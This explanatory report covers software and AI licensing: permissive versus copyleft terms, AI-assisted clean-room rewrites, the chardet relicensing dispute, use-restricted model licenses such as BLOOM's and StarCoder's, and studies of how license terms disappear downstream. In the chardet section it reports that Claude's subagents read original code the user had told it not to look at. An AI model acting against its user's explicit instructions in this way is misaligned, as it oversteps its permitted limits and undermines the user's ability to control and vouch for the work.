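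Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy, who already maintained a popular fork of Redmon's code, published YOLOv4 with two researchers in Taiwan. Redmon's departure drew attention to his reasons and deprived the field of his future work, but it did not stop anyone from building or using detectors. He also had no legal way to stop a successor, because he had put his code in the public domain.

Ultralytics, a company Redmon had no part in, released YOLOv5 in June 2020. It now offers its detectors under the AGPL and sells an enterprise license that removes the duty to share source code. A firm that wants to put the software in a closed product has to pay, publish its code or choose another detector. Ultralytics says the AGPL also covers models that customers train with its software, which raises the same unsettled question as share-alike datasets.

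This gives Ultralytics power to collect fees, but it doesn't address Redmon's concerns. A company that sells cameras for tracking protesters can buy the enterprise license. A police force that runs the software internally would owe source code only to its own officers, if to anyone. Fontana noted that businesses often offer the AGPL alongside a paid license.

Free substitutes limit even a project's power to collect fees. In 2021 Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, released a detector called YOLOX under the Apache license, which allows free commercial use. The United States had put Megvii on a trade blacklist two years earlier over surveillance in Xinjiang, and it was presumably the kind of company Redmon had in mind.

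### Asahi Linux

The Asahi Linux project makes Linux run on Macs with Apple's own chips. Its developers have to work out much of the hardware's behavior by watching how Apple's software controls it. The project's *Progress Report* (2026), published in November with Linux 7.3, describes how one developer worked on support for Thunderbolt ports for nearly five years, between other tasks. The work was difficult partly because the signal for resetting a port's controller was hidden among seemingly random writes to a different part of the chip.

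The project announced in that report that it was moving all its code from the MIT license to the GPL, version 2 or later. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the reasons. The developers had learned of several attempts to replace the project and make money from Linux on Apple hardware. In extreme cases, people had taken unfinished code from contributors' personal repositories and published it without credit, or had "lazily rewritten" it with a language model to hide its origin. The developers also cited AI labs' demand for training data and hostility toward free software.

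They cited Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux. Companies had built closed commercial products on its permissively licensed code, so in 2002 the project moved to the LGPL to push them to share their improvements.

Asahi did not name any culprits. *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (Prakash, 2026) mentions two recent forks that use AI-assisted development, but only as context. Asahi bans such development from its own code. One of the forks, Gravity Linux, is open source, sells nothing and openly credits its use of AI. The GPL would allow a fork like that to continue.

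Asahi's developers were only partly right when they wrote that the MIT license "explicitly allows" what had happened. Prakash points out that removing the copyright notice already breaches the MIT license, and people who ignored its one real condition may ignore the GPL too. Switching to the GPL matters more for a company that follows the rules. Under the MIT license, such a company could keep the notice and sell a closed product based on Asahi's code, whereas the GPL would require it to publish its source.

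The GPL adds little protection against rewriting. If a rewritten driver is legally a derivative of Asahi's code, publishing it without the notice already broke the old license. If it isn't a derivative, neither license applies. Copyright also doesn't cover the facts about hardware that a driver reveals. Once Asahi has published how to reset the Thunderbolt controller, a rival can write different code that does the same thing. The GPL doesn't mention AI training, and courts will have to decide whether its conditions affect a model trained on GPL code.

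Prakash notes that the announcement did not say whether past contributors had agreed. The MIT license probably allows Asahi to make the change without their consent, but it also allows anyone to keep using the earlier code on the old terms. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing* (2026) reports that the transition had begun but was not complete.

The burden falls partly on the BSD systems, a family of open-source operating systems separate from Linux. Asahi originally chose the MIT license so that they could share its work. According to Slashdot, the change drew criticism from the BSD side in particular, and OpenBSD relies on m1n1, Asahi's program for starting up a Mac. BSD developers generally prefer permissive licenses, but anyone who distributed a BSD system with GPL drivers copied into it would have to follow the GPL. The developers can keep the older MIT code, but someone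 would have to update it for each new Mac. Nobody has accused them of taking anything improperly, so they are bystanders, much like Chef's other customers.

### How an agent rewrites a program

Copyright protects how a program is written, but not the underlying idea or what the program does, so anyone may write a program that behaves like an existing one. The careful way to do this is clean-room development. One team studies the original and writes a detailed specification that contains none of its code. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the specification. If parts of the two programs then look alike, the separation between the teams is good evidence that nobody copied them.

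12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* explains how AI agents imitate a clean room. One session of a model reads the code and writes a specification, and a fresh session writes a program from it. In other cases, the agent reads the public documentation instead of the source code, writes a first version, runs the original project's tests on it and corrects whatever fails. A large test suite is especially useful because it shows exactly how the program should behave in thousands of situations.

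In one of Bleasel's recent examples, from October 2026, Theo Browne's agents translated the compiler for TypeScript, a popular programming language, from Go into Rust, and the new version passes nearly all of the official tests. In another, an employee of the database company Neon recreated the company's web console in about half a day for around $100, to argue that the console was never the valuable part. The Neon example is therefore weak evidence of what it would cost to copy the database behind the console.

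AI companies' own code can be rewritten in the same way. According to an account that 12 Grams of Carbon quotes, after the code of Anthropic's Claude Code leaked, a developer who feared a copyright claim used OpenAI's agent to rewrite about 512,000 lines in another programming language overnight.

Every license that relies on users having no alternative becomes weaker as software becomes cheaper to rewrite. In the earlier example, a deployer complied with a license because complying cost $300,000 and replacing the component cost $400,000. If an agent cut the replacement cost to $40,000, the deployer would replace the component, however strictly the courts enforced the license.

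The comparison with a clean room has an obvious weakness. A model has probably been trained on the code of any popular open-source project, so even a fresh session may not be independent of the original. 12 Grams of Carbon stresses that no court has tested the theory.

### The chardet dispute

The best-documented dispute concerns chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding, the scheme that turns its bytes into letters. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 by converting C++ code from Mozilla, and it inherited that code's LGPL license. Dan Blanchard took over maintenance in 2012. The LGPL later kept chardet out of Python's standard library, the modules that come with the language. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes Blanchard's 2021 complaint that there was no real way to relicense it.

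Blanchard made version 7.0.0 with Claude in five days and released it under the MIT license on March 2, 2026. The chardet *Changelog* (2026) describes it as a "ground-up" rewrite that keeps the same name and interface and runs up to 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0.

Pilgrim objected that the maintainers had no right to change the license. He argued that calling the new version a complete rewrite made no difference because they had had "ample exposure" to the original, and that using a code generator gave them no additional rights.

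Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, responds with transcripts of the work. He told Claude to start from an empty repository and not to look at the old code, but he concedes that the process only approximated a clean room. He knew the old code well, and Claude had trained on it and could describe its design from memory, with some errors.

The transcripts show that Claude read some of it. In his summary, Blanchard attributes this to subagents, helper sessions that Claude starts by itself, acting against his instructions. But his detailed log shows that he requested some of the readings himself, from files he had written almost entirely. In the most serious case, which he did not request, subagents read all 567 lines of a central file, though only after Claude had finished the new detection engine. Blanchard had written 510 of those lines and Pilgrim 32.

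Blanchard then compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores variable names and formatting. It measured an average similarity of 0.04% and a maximum of 1.30% between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0, compared with a maximum of 80% between 5.2.0 and 6.0.0. He also searched the new version for lines by Pilgrim and found none.

These results rule out wholesale copying, but they don't settle whether the new program derives from the old one. The search for Pilgrim's lines would also find nothing if someone had reworded every line. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language. The similarity would be low, yet most people would agree that the translation derived from the original.

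The change in design is better evidence. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel and picked the most confident result. The new one passes the text through 12 stages, each of which either gives an answer or narrows the possibilities. Blanchard applies a test from the 1992 American case *Computer Associates v. Altai*. A court breaks a program into levels, from its overall structure to its individual lines, sets aside whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, standard idioms and anything the task requires, and compares the rest. Blanchard argues that the two programs share nothing that copyright protects, and that a clean room is useful evidence in court but not a legal requirement.

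Fontana, who co-wrote version 3 of the LGPL, reached a similar conclusion in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. He saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL because, to his knowledge, nobody had identified protected material that survived in it. On the published evidence, Blanchard has the better case, but his argument wouldn't protect someone whose agent kept the old design and changed only the wording. No court has ruled on AI-assisted rewriting, and Corbet thought a lawsuit by Pilgrim would be expensive and uncertain.

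It is also unclear who owns code that an AI has written. In 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who wanted copyright for a picture that he credited entirely to his AI system. Code that a person has planned and reviewed may have a better chance of being copyrighted. Blanchard later moved chardet to 0BSD, a license with no conditions, so he has little to lose if nobody owns the code. But a GPL project that relied heavily on AI could find itself unable to enforce its terms, which depend on copyright.

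Much of the anger was about Blanchard's reuse of the project's name. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that the rewrite was fine, but that Blanchard made a mistake by reusing the old name, repository and registry listing. Blanchard replied that chardet has 130 million downloads a month, and that many projects would never have switched to a new package and would have been left with a slower and less accurate version.

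His reply also shows that his power came from controlling the project's releases, which let Blanchard deliver Claude's new program to the old program's users. An outsider with an equally good rewrite would have had to persuade projects to switch one at a time. Anyone who prefers the LGPL version can still use 6.0.0 or fork it.

12 Grams of Carbon proposes the Ship of Theseus license, a two-sentence addition to a project's main license. It defines any functionally equivalent software produced with AI as a derivative work, even if no code matches. This probably can't work under copyright law, because an author can't extend copyright to ideas by announcing it. The blog also argues, more modestly, that a clear statement of the author's wishes might persuade a cautious company lawyer to advise against a rewrite. That seems possible, but it would mostly affect companies that were already careful.

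### Are trust and expertise harder to copy?

Bleasel argues that open-source users need people who check the code, keep it running and understand the problem well enough to fix the next fault. The code itself was never what made open source valuable, he says, because anyone could always copy it. His main example is vinext, Cloudflare's AI-assisted rebuild of the web framework Next.js. In vinext's first week, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, reported seven vulnerabilities, and the security firm Hacktron found 24. One of them leaked users' sessions between requests. Vercel had a commercial reason to look for flaws in a rival's product, but Hacktron's findings suggest that the problem was real.

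Vinext has since reached version 1.0, and Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js on its platform. Cloudflare's agents follow changes to Next.js every day, which Bleasel sees as proof that the company still depends on the Next.js team. That dependence gives the team little power as long as they work in public, because Cloudflare can copy each improvement soon after it appears.

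The team could stop Cloudflare only by hiding its work from everyone. The scheduling company Cal.com closed its code in April 2026, although its stated reason was that AI scanners help attackers find flaws. It kept a smaller version available under the MIT license, without some of the main features. Discourse, which makes forum software, rejected that reasoning and kept its code open.

Asahi is a harder test of Bleasel's argument, because few projects require rarer skills. In November, its developers reported that they had got as far as drawing a triangle on the M3's graphics processor. Prakash describes several forks, including Aurora Silicon, whose developers say their graphics driver already runs on chips from the M1 to the M5. The fork started from Asahi's driver, so it owes a great deal to Asahi's experts. But if the driver works as described, developers with AI tools have gone further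 than those experts on the newer chips, and other maintainers would be unwise to assume that their expertise will protect them for long.

### Buying the tool makers

AI companies have also paid for expertise directly. Anthropic bought Bun, which makes software for running JavaScript, and OpenAI announced a deal to buy Astral, whose tools uv and Ruff manage and check Python code. Bun had no revenue, and its code was under an MIT license. Bleasel points out that either company could have forked the code for free, and concludes that they were paying for the people.

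Anthropic had a practical reason to hire Bun's developers. It distributes Claude Code as a program built with Bun, so a serious fault in Bun could break Claude Code. Now that it employs the developers, it doesn't depend on outsiders to fix such a fault. The purchases may also have had other motives, such as recruiting good engineers in a competitive market.

A purchase gives a deployer a fourth option, besides complying with the license, replacing the component or breaching the license. It is the most pleasant of the four for maintainers, and it shows that their knowledge is worth money even when their code is free. But they exchange their leverage for money, and the purchase does not restrict how the buyer uses the software. A maintainer with strong objections to AI could refuse to sell, but the company could then fork the code and try to hire another contributor.

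The purchases also affect the tools' other users. Anthropic's competitors, for example, can still use Bun, but they now rely on developers who work for Anthropic. The permissive license lets them fork Bun at any time, though they would first have to find other people who understand it.

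## How do licenses that forbid certain uses work, and who adopts them?

Joseph Redmon couldn't stop armies from using YOLO by leaving computer vision, because his license terms let anyone use it for any purpose. The GPL wouldn't have stopped them either. *Copyleft licenses are not “restrictive”* (DeVault, 2024) points out that copyleft puts obligations on people who share software but lets them use it for any purpose, including a nuclear weapons program. A creator who objects to a particular use needs a license that forbids it.

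### From the JSON license to BLOOM

Douglas Crockford wrote a famous early license that restricts use for his software for JSON, a common data format. He added the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" to the MIT license. As Contractor and colleagues note, most users can convince themselves they aren't doing evil, so the sentence excludes hardly anyone.

In September 2019, the month of the dispute over Chef's contract with ICE, the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids using software to harm people. Later versions refer to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so users no longer have to guess what the author thinks is harmful. That same month, Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer who blogs as mjg59 (2019), explained that such licenses appeal to people because copyleft protects the freedom to share code but doesn't stop anyone from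 using that code to deny people other basic freedoms.

Researchers had proposed responsible AI licenses in 2018, but few developers used them until BigScience, an international research collaboration, released the language model BLOOM in 2022. BigScience (2022) kept the Apache license for the resources used to develop the model and wrote new terms for the model itself, dated May 19. In August it published a version for any model, called Open RAIL-M. The M stands for "model", and "Open" means that anyone may use, change and redistribute the model for free, as long as the restrictions go with it. By that August, the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had already adapted the BLOOM license for their own model, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*.

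### What the license contains

The August 2022 license from BigScience begins by granting users a perpetual, worldwide, free and irrevocable copyright license to copy, distribute and sublicense the model, plus a similar license for any patents involved.

An attachment lists 13 forbidden uses. Some are already illegal in most places, such as exploiting minors, and one is breaking any law. Others go further, forbidding users to generate medical advice, impersonate people without their consent or publish machine-generated content without saying that a machine made it. The list doesn't mention weapons and has no clause specifically about war, so an army could use the model to plan its supply routes unless another clause forbade it.

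Anyone who passes the model on must include the restrictions as "an enforceable provision" in their own agreement with the next user and supply a copy of the license. The rest of that agreement can be different. These requirements also apply to companies that keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, whereas the GPL's would not.

The restrictions also apply to the model's derivatives, including versions trained further (fine-tuned) for a particular task and new models trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. The license also covers the source code that comes with the model, but the use restrictions don't apply to that code. A company with enough money could use BLOOM's code to train new weights from scratch without being bound by the restrictions.

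BigScience claims no rights in the model's outputs, but the license restricts how users may use them. It's unclear how this affects someone who only receives an output, such as a generated image, because that person hasn't accepted any agreement and the licensor claims no rights in the image.

The license is weakest on what happens after a violation. A user who sues over patents loses the patent license, but no clause ends the copyright license of a user who harasses people. The copyright grant is "subject to" the license's terms, so the licensor could argue that a violation ends it, but the grant is also irrevocable. The licensor reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely, but it cannot do this to a file on someone else's computer.

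BigCode, a related project, fixed some of this in its 2023 license for StarCoder, a model that writes code. The license drops the word "irrevocable" and makes compliance with the restrictions a condition of the grant. It is also worded as both a license of rights and a contract. BigCode acknowledges in its FAQ that the model has no built-in way to shut off a user, although a company that hosts the model can cancel a customer's access.

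Neither version makes clear who must act against a violator. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asked who could enforce the "enforceable provision" in BigScience's wording. If a company improves BigScience's model and one of the company's users harasses someone with it, the license doesn't specify whether the victim or BigScience can sue, or whether the company must.

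### A city buys a face-matching tool

Suppose a laboratory releases an image model under the BigScience license. A vendor fine-tunes it to compare faces and sells a city access to the resulting tool. A detective uploads a picture from a street camera, and the tool returns the ten most similar faces from the city's arrest photos. The detective then decides whom to investigate.

The fine-tuned model is a derivative, and hosting it counts as distribution, so the vendor has to bind the city to the restrictions. The last restriction forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, the administration of justice, or immigration and asylum processes. A list of possible suspects is such information, so the detective's search breaks the license. The vendor would have a weak defense if it argued that the clause's examples are about predicting crimes, whereas the tool helps solve one that has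 already happened. The clause introduces its examples with "such as", which doesn't normally limit a rule to the examples.

BigCode's wording would probably allow the same search, because its clause on law enforcement forbids only "fully automated decision making" and here a detective makes the decision. The table compares how the two licenses treat several possible uses, assuming local law permits all of them.

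| Use by the city | BigScience wording, 2022 | BigCode wording, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A detective looks for a robbery suspect and reviews the matches | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| The system recognizes jaywalkers and fines them automatically | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The welfare office looks for people who have registered twice, and an official reviews each match | Unclear | Probably allowed |
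| City staff open doors with their faces, and the tool fails more often for one ethnic group | Forbidden if the failures count as discrimination | Allowed unless the city intends to discriminate |

The welfare case depends on whether checking for fraud counts as law enforcement. The BigScience clause gives predicting fraud as an example, which suggests that checking for it might count, but a welfare official is not a police officer and may never refer anyone for prosecution. For the doors, BigScience forbids uses that have "the effect of discriminating", while BigCode forbids only uses that someone intends to be discriminatory. The BigScience rule therefore covers a careless city as well as a malicious one. But it doesn't say how large a difference in error rates counts as discrimination, and few face-matching tools have exactly the same error rate for every group.

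BigCode's rule also has a gap, because the license doesn't define "fully automated". The city could probably comply by having someone click a button. If the detective spends three seconds on each list and nearly always picks the first face, a person formally makes the decision, but the tool effectively determines who the suspect is.

The broader wording also covers uses that the licensor might approve of. For example, police often search for lost children or injured people without identification, and a strict reader could call this law enforcement. The RAIL Initiative tells users who think their forbidden use is harmless to ask the licensor for permission. This is much less practical when the licensor is a disbanded project than when it is a laboratory that users can still contact.

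The BigScience and BigCode versions of the license differ most on immigration enforcement, the kind of work that led Seth Vargo to delete Chef Sugar. An immigration agency that used a model to gather information for deportation cases would violate the BigScience license, but BigCode's would allow this as long as an official made each decision.

### How many models carry use restrictions?

The best figures on adoption come from two counts of models on Hugging Face. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) found that RAILs grew from 1% of licensed models in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24% in January 2024. The follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), put their share at 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licenses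 such as MIT and Apache.

The follow-up covered 1,704,180 models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. The percentages must refer to the licensed models, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million would be more than the number that had a license. About 79,000 models therefore have use restrictions, less than 5% of all models on the site.

The 2024 count listed 3,566 models under Meta's Llama 2 license separately, although that license also forbids certain uses. The later count includes all licenses with use restrictions as RAILs, so a fair comparison requires adding the Llama 2 models to the 2024 count.

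| | January 2024 | Spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a license | 174,163 | About 650,000 |
| Models with use restrictions | 45,266 | About 79,000 |
| Share of licensed models | 26% | 12% |

So the number of restricted models rose by about three-quarters while their share fell by more than half. If few models disappeared from the site in that time, only about 7% of the newly licensed models had use restrictions. The 2025 paper describes adoption as increasing, which is true of the number of restricted models but not of their share.

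The most likely explanation is that people changed which models they build on. In the 2024 count, image generators were the most common kind of model with a RAIL, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. Thousands of hobbyists fine-tuned it and published the results, each of which counts as another restricted model. The decision by Stable Diffusion's makers to use a RAIL could therefore account for a large part of the total. Later, many developers built on language models with permissive licenses, such as Alibaba's Qwen and those of the French company Mistral, which increased the number of models without use restrictions.

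For the same reason, the counts are weak evidence of how many people thought about use restrictions and chose them. The 2024 paper includes interviews with four developers who did. They wanted to share their work but worried about misuse, and one said that licensing was "not our expertise". Restricted models were also less prominent by downloads. RAILs came fourth, behind Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licenses.

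Deliberate choice is easier to see on a website that McDuff and colleagues launched in March 2024, where developers can assemble their own RAIL. Ten restrictions are compulsory and 15 are optional. By May 2025 visitors had made 308 licenses, not counting those with no name or with "test" in the name. About half of the users customized the restrictions. Nearly half of the licenses covered source code, which suggests some demand beyond models. The most common type allowed only research, a much stricter limit than anything in OpenRAIL. But 308 is far fewer than 79,000, and developers may not have released anything under the licenses they made.

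### Which large developers use them now?

The 2025 paper lists Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, among the well-known language models with use restrictions. Qwen, Mistral, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi had none. Smaller organizations sometimes restrict use for more specific reasons. According to the RAIL Initiative, SIL International, which works on minority languages, wrote its own RAIL to protect indigenous communities from misuse of models of their languages.

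Since then, two of the most prominent developers have moved to permissive licenses. The Chinese company DeepSeek restricted the use of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license in January 2025 and V4 under the same license in April 2026. That month, Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache license, although earlier versions keep their list of prohibited uses.

Meta, by contrast, kept an acceptable-use policy for Llama 4, released in April 2025, and launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. A company that runs its model as a service can still forbid certain uses and enforce its rules by closing accounts.

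Some developers have changed their licenses, sometimes more than once. Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source license and back to a RAIL. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, first released its Dolma dataset with use restrictions and then dropped them, which allowed it to release its OLMo models, trained on Dolma, under the Apache license. McDuff and colleagues think developers are uneasy about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

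Competition probably matters too, because a company whose lawyers dislike Gemma's restrictions can switch to Qwen, just as the deployer in the earlier example replaced a component when that was cheaper than complying. A developer that wants its model to be widely used therefore has a reason to drop its restrictions, and each developer that does makes it easier for companies to avoid the models that are still restricted.

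### Clauses against AI in ordinary code

A few programmers have added terms about AI to software that isn't AI. Some concern training, and others concern what AI systems may do with the finished program. For example, a clause in jqwik's user guide tells coding agents not to use the library.

The calendar program Remind, licensed under version 2 of the GPL, had a note from its maintainer, Dianne Skoll, forbidding anyone to train an AI model on its code unless they released everything the model produced under the GPL too. Taken literally, the note would require a company that trained a chatbot on Remind and millions of other programs to release all of the chatbot's output under the GPL, including any poems it wrote.

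In February 2026, the licensing lawyer Richard Fontana commented on the news site LWN that the note probably made the license different from the ordinary GPL, and asked whether Remind was still free software (rfontana, 2026, *Is it free software?*). Skoll changed the note the same day. Another reader, epa (2026), thought the new wording only made explicit how the law already applies to any GPL code. The note gives Remind no protection that other GPL programs lack if epa is right, and at most states what Skoll believes if epa is wrong.

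Adding restrictions to the GPL also conflicts with the license's purpose, since the Free Software Foundation wrote it to guarantee users' freedom. Siewicz (2023) condemns unauthorized variants of the license in *Protecting free software against confusing additional restrictions*. Since 2007, the license has let users delete such restrictions, according to a foundation statement quoted in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*. That right came with version 3, so users of a program available only under version 2 don't have it.

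The file-sharing program ccBT combines licenses even more awkwardly. Its users have to comply with both the GPL, which allows use for any purpose, and a RAIL, which doesn't. A sole author can publish code on contradictory terms, but anyone else who shares a modified version can't comply with both licenses, because the RAIL requires them to impose further restrictions on recipients and the GPL forbids it.

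These clauses are too few and too new for anyone to have measured their effect. Even if a ban on training worked, a police force could still run Remind on its own computers.

### Should a license restrict what people do?

BigCode's license restricts how people can use its models, so it doesn't meet the Open Source Definition, which bans limits on fields of endeavor. BigCode doesn't call the license open source. People disagree about whether the ban is a good one.

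Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, argues in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that licenses shouldn't restrict how people use software. Besides the practical problem of accumulating conditions, he thinks some restrictions couldn't be enforced. Licenses depend on the state to enforce them, and a state that tortures people will ignore a license that forbids torture or have the case dismissed on grounds of national security. He also objects to giving developers this power at all. People disagree about what is harmful, and he himself supports animal experiments and some military uses that others would ban. In his view, a company that sells pens shouldn't control what its customers write, even though some of them will write terrible things.

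The argument about torture is convincing for a national security agency, but less so for the city in the example. Cities have procurement lawyers and can be sued. A vendor who has signed a contract to pass on the restrictions also has more to fear from breaking them than a secret police force does.

Stallman thinks that developers who want to influence how people use their software should do so by choosing which features to write. This works well for ordinary programs but is harder for a general-purpose model, because training gives it many abilities that nobody wrote as separate features. In the example, the laboratory released an image model, and the vendor turned it into a face matcher with only some further training.

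In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation applied the argument to AI and called RAILs nonfree and unethical. It considers a license unethical by definition if it denies users their freedom, according to the summary reproduced in *RAIL* (wxie, 2026). Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* includes longer passages, in which the foundation adds that RAILs don't give users what they need to control their own computing, such as the training data, training settings and source code. So a developer can market a model as responsible while keeping power over the people who use it. To reduce injustice, the foundation recommends strong copyleft licenses, public support for free software, and handing copyrights to organizations that can afford to enforce them.

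The complaint about missing training data is fair but not specific to RAILs, since most models under the Apache or MIT license also come without their training data. Dropping the use restrictions from BLOOM's license wouldn't give its users anything more to study. The complaint that developers keep power over users is stronger. A use restriction moves a decision from the user to the licensor, who may later decide differently from what contributors and users expected. For example, Meta's policy for Llama forbids military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defense agencies and their contractors.

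Supporters of use restrictions base their case on the author's responsibility. BigCode says a model's creators should do as much as they can to prevent harm from it while still releasing it openly. Nobody is obliged to publish a model, and Contractor and colleagues present restrictions as a compromise between keeping it private and giving up all control. On this view, users lose nothing they were entitled to and gain a model the author might otherwise have withheld.

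Contractor and colleagues also argue that developers often know about weaknesses that legislators don't. For example, they suggest forbidding the use of an object detector that works badly in poor light for security and surveillance, where footage is often dark. People could accept such a clause without agreeing about the morality of surveillance. However, honest users could learn the same thing from a warning in the documentation, and a ban would stop even someone who had fixed the problem with better training data.

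Some public bodies also support these licenses. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, the French government's center of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licenses forbid unethical use.

There is little evidence on whether the restrictions deter anyone. The RAIL Initiative argues that they work even if nobody enforces them, because a licensor always could. The JSON license's ban on evil is vague, but Crockford has said that IBM's lawyers took it seriously enough to ask him for an exception, because they couldn't be sure that the company's customers would comply. He says he gave IBM and its "minions" permission "to use JSLint for evil", referring to another of his programs under the same license. But the ban also drove away people who had no plans to do evil. In 2016, the Apache Software Foundation told the hundreds of open-source projects it oversees to stop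 including code under the JSON license.

Lawyers disagree about whether such vague terms have legal force. Mitchell (2023), in *Where is the rule that makes vague license rules legal no-ops?*, challenges those who doubt it to name the legal rule that would cancel a term just because it is vague. A company that can't predict how a court would rule has a reason to be careful.

In his analysis of Open RAIL-M, Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat can deter people if they read the terms and someone could find them and hold them to account. He suspects that some developers mainly want to feel less guilty about releasing their work, and a weak license is enough for that. Developers who want the restrictions to work could require downstream companies to enforce them and report suspected violations, and could let victims sue. In the example of the city, a man the police arrested because of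 a false match could then sue without waiting for a laboratory that may not know about him.

Stronger enforcement has its own dangers. The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’*, part of a handbook for researchers, warns that license holders would tend to pursue institutions small enough to be hurt by a lawsuit or rich enough to pay a settlement, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. It also warns that if a manufacturer could remotely disable gene-sequencing machines used in unlicensed ways, it might disable one that a poor country was keeping running with unofficial parts during an epidemic.

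## Do use restrictions survive as models are passed on?

In the example of the city that buys a face-matching tool, the laboratory's ban on police use reaches the detective only if the vendor writes it into the city's contract.

Outsiders rarely see such contracts, so researchers study the license labels on public websites instead. AI-specific terms have usually disappeared from these labels by the time a model reaches an application. Their disappearance is the main evidence of license laundering, but it is weak evidence about how people use the models.

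### How to trace a license

The largest studies come from James Jewitt and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada. For an audit published in February 2026, they began with 1.92 million models on Hugging Face. They traced each model back to its training datasets and the model it was built from, when its page named them. To find applications that use the models, they searched GitHub for each model's full name, such as microsoft/codebert-base. Because a name may appear only in a comment, they kept a Python file only if it contained a command that loads the model. They then used a program called ScanCode to compare each application's license files with more than 32,000 known license texts and variants.

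Jewitt and colleagues used a similar method in their July 2026 study to assemble 232,270 chains. Each chain consists of one dataset, one model trained on it and one application that loads the model, so a popular component appears in many chains. MiniLM, with 21 declared datasets and 1,656 applications, could account for as many as 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. Percentages of chains therefore don't measure the share of developers, and a few popular projects can affect them heavily.

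The chains are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare any training data, the researchers chose popular ones, and private company code isn't included. License terms may be lost more often than the chains show if publishers who disclose their data are more careful about licenses than others, but nobody knows whether they are.

### What happened to the labels

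In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three components had no recognizable license. A few well-known datasets account for much of this. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labeled photographs, was used in 243 models, which were in turn used in 1,709 applications. Of those models, 208 had a license label. The count treats ImageNet as having no recognizable license, but its creators limit the images to non-commercial research and education. Its users may therefore be ignoring a restriction rather than guessing at unknown rights.

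The other 87,639 chains had a license at every stage. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of the cases where the dataset had them. Each category of terms that imposes heavier obligations survived in less than 7%. For example, share-alike terms reached the application in 739 of 15,678 chains. The Chinese dataset wukong100m, whose license bans commercial use and derivatives, had 89 downstream models, none of which kept such terms.

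AI-specific licenses, which include the RAILs and Meta's Llama licenses, survived 55.8% of the steps from dataset to model but only 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Most of the applications that dropped these licenses had a permissive license instead.

### StarCoder

The July study found 321 applications that load StarCoder, BigCode's code-writing model, and have a recognizable license. The researchers checked whether each application included an AI-specific license, which it could do while keeping the MIT license for its own code. Only seven of the 321 did.

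Most of the 314 applications probably comply with BigCode's license, which covers the model's weights and states that it does not cover source code. Anyone who shares the model, including by offering it as an online service, must pass on the restrictions. A typical application on GitHub does neither. It contains a command that downloads StarCoder from Hugging Face when the program runs, and the researchers found the applications by searching for that command. The repositories are unlikely to contain the model itself, because its 15.5 billion weights take up about 31 gigabytes at two bytes each, and GitHub normally rejects files larger than 100 megabytes.

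Someone who runs such an application usually gets the model from BigCode's own page. On the *StarCoder* page, visitors must tick a box to accept the use restrictions before downloading anything. These users have a chance to read the restrictions even if the application's license doesn't mention them.

According to BigCode's FAQ, a company that fine-tunes StarCoder and sells a coding assistant must put the same restrictions, or similar ones, into its terms of service. A researcher who checked only the license on the company's code couldn't tell whether it had done so. The company's customers never see BigCode's checkbox, so if the company leaves the restrictions out, they may never learn, for example, that they must not publish the assistant's output without saying that a machine wrote it.

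Jewitt and colleagues examined license labels, so their claim that no record of the prohibitions survives for the 314 applications is too strong. An application's documentation or terms of service could still mention the prohibitions.

A missing license label doesn't prove that someone used a model in a forbidden way. A program that completes lines of Python breaks none of StarCoder's use restrictions, whatever its license files contain. Someone could also write malware with an application that has all the required license files. None of these studies measured what people did with the models.

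### Why the 2025 and 2026 figures differ

*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that 35.5% of transitions from a model to an application removed restrictive clauses. The July 2026 study found that applications dropped AI-specific licenses about 96% of the time. The two percentages have different denominators. The 35.5% is a share of all the transitions the researchers could classify, including those from permissively licensed models, which have few restrictions to remove. The 96% is a share only of transitions from models with AI-specific licenses.

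| | 2025 study | July 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Models included | More than 20 likes on Hugging Face | Popular, with declared training data |
| Unit | One model and one application | One dataset, one model and one application |
| Number of units | 362,424 | 232,270, of which 87,639 had a license at every stage |
| Overall result | 35.5% broke the researchers' rules | 37.5% of the fully licensed chains lost a category of terms |
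| AI-specific licenses kept by applications | 0.4% | 4.2% |

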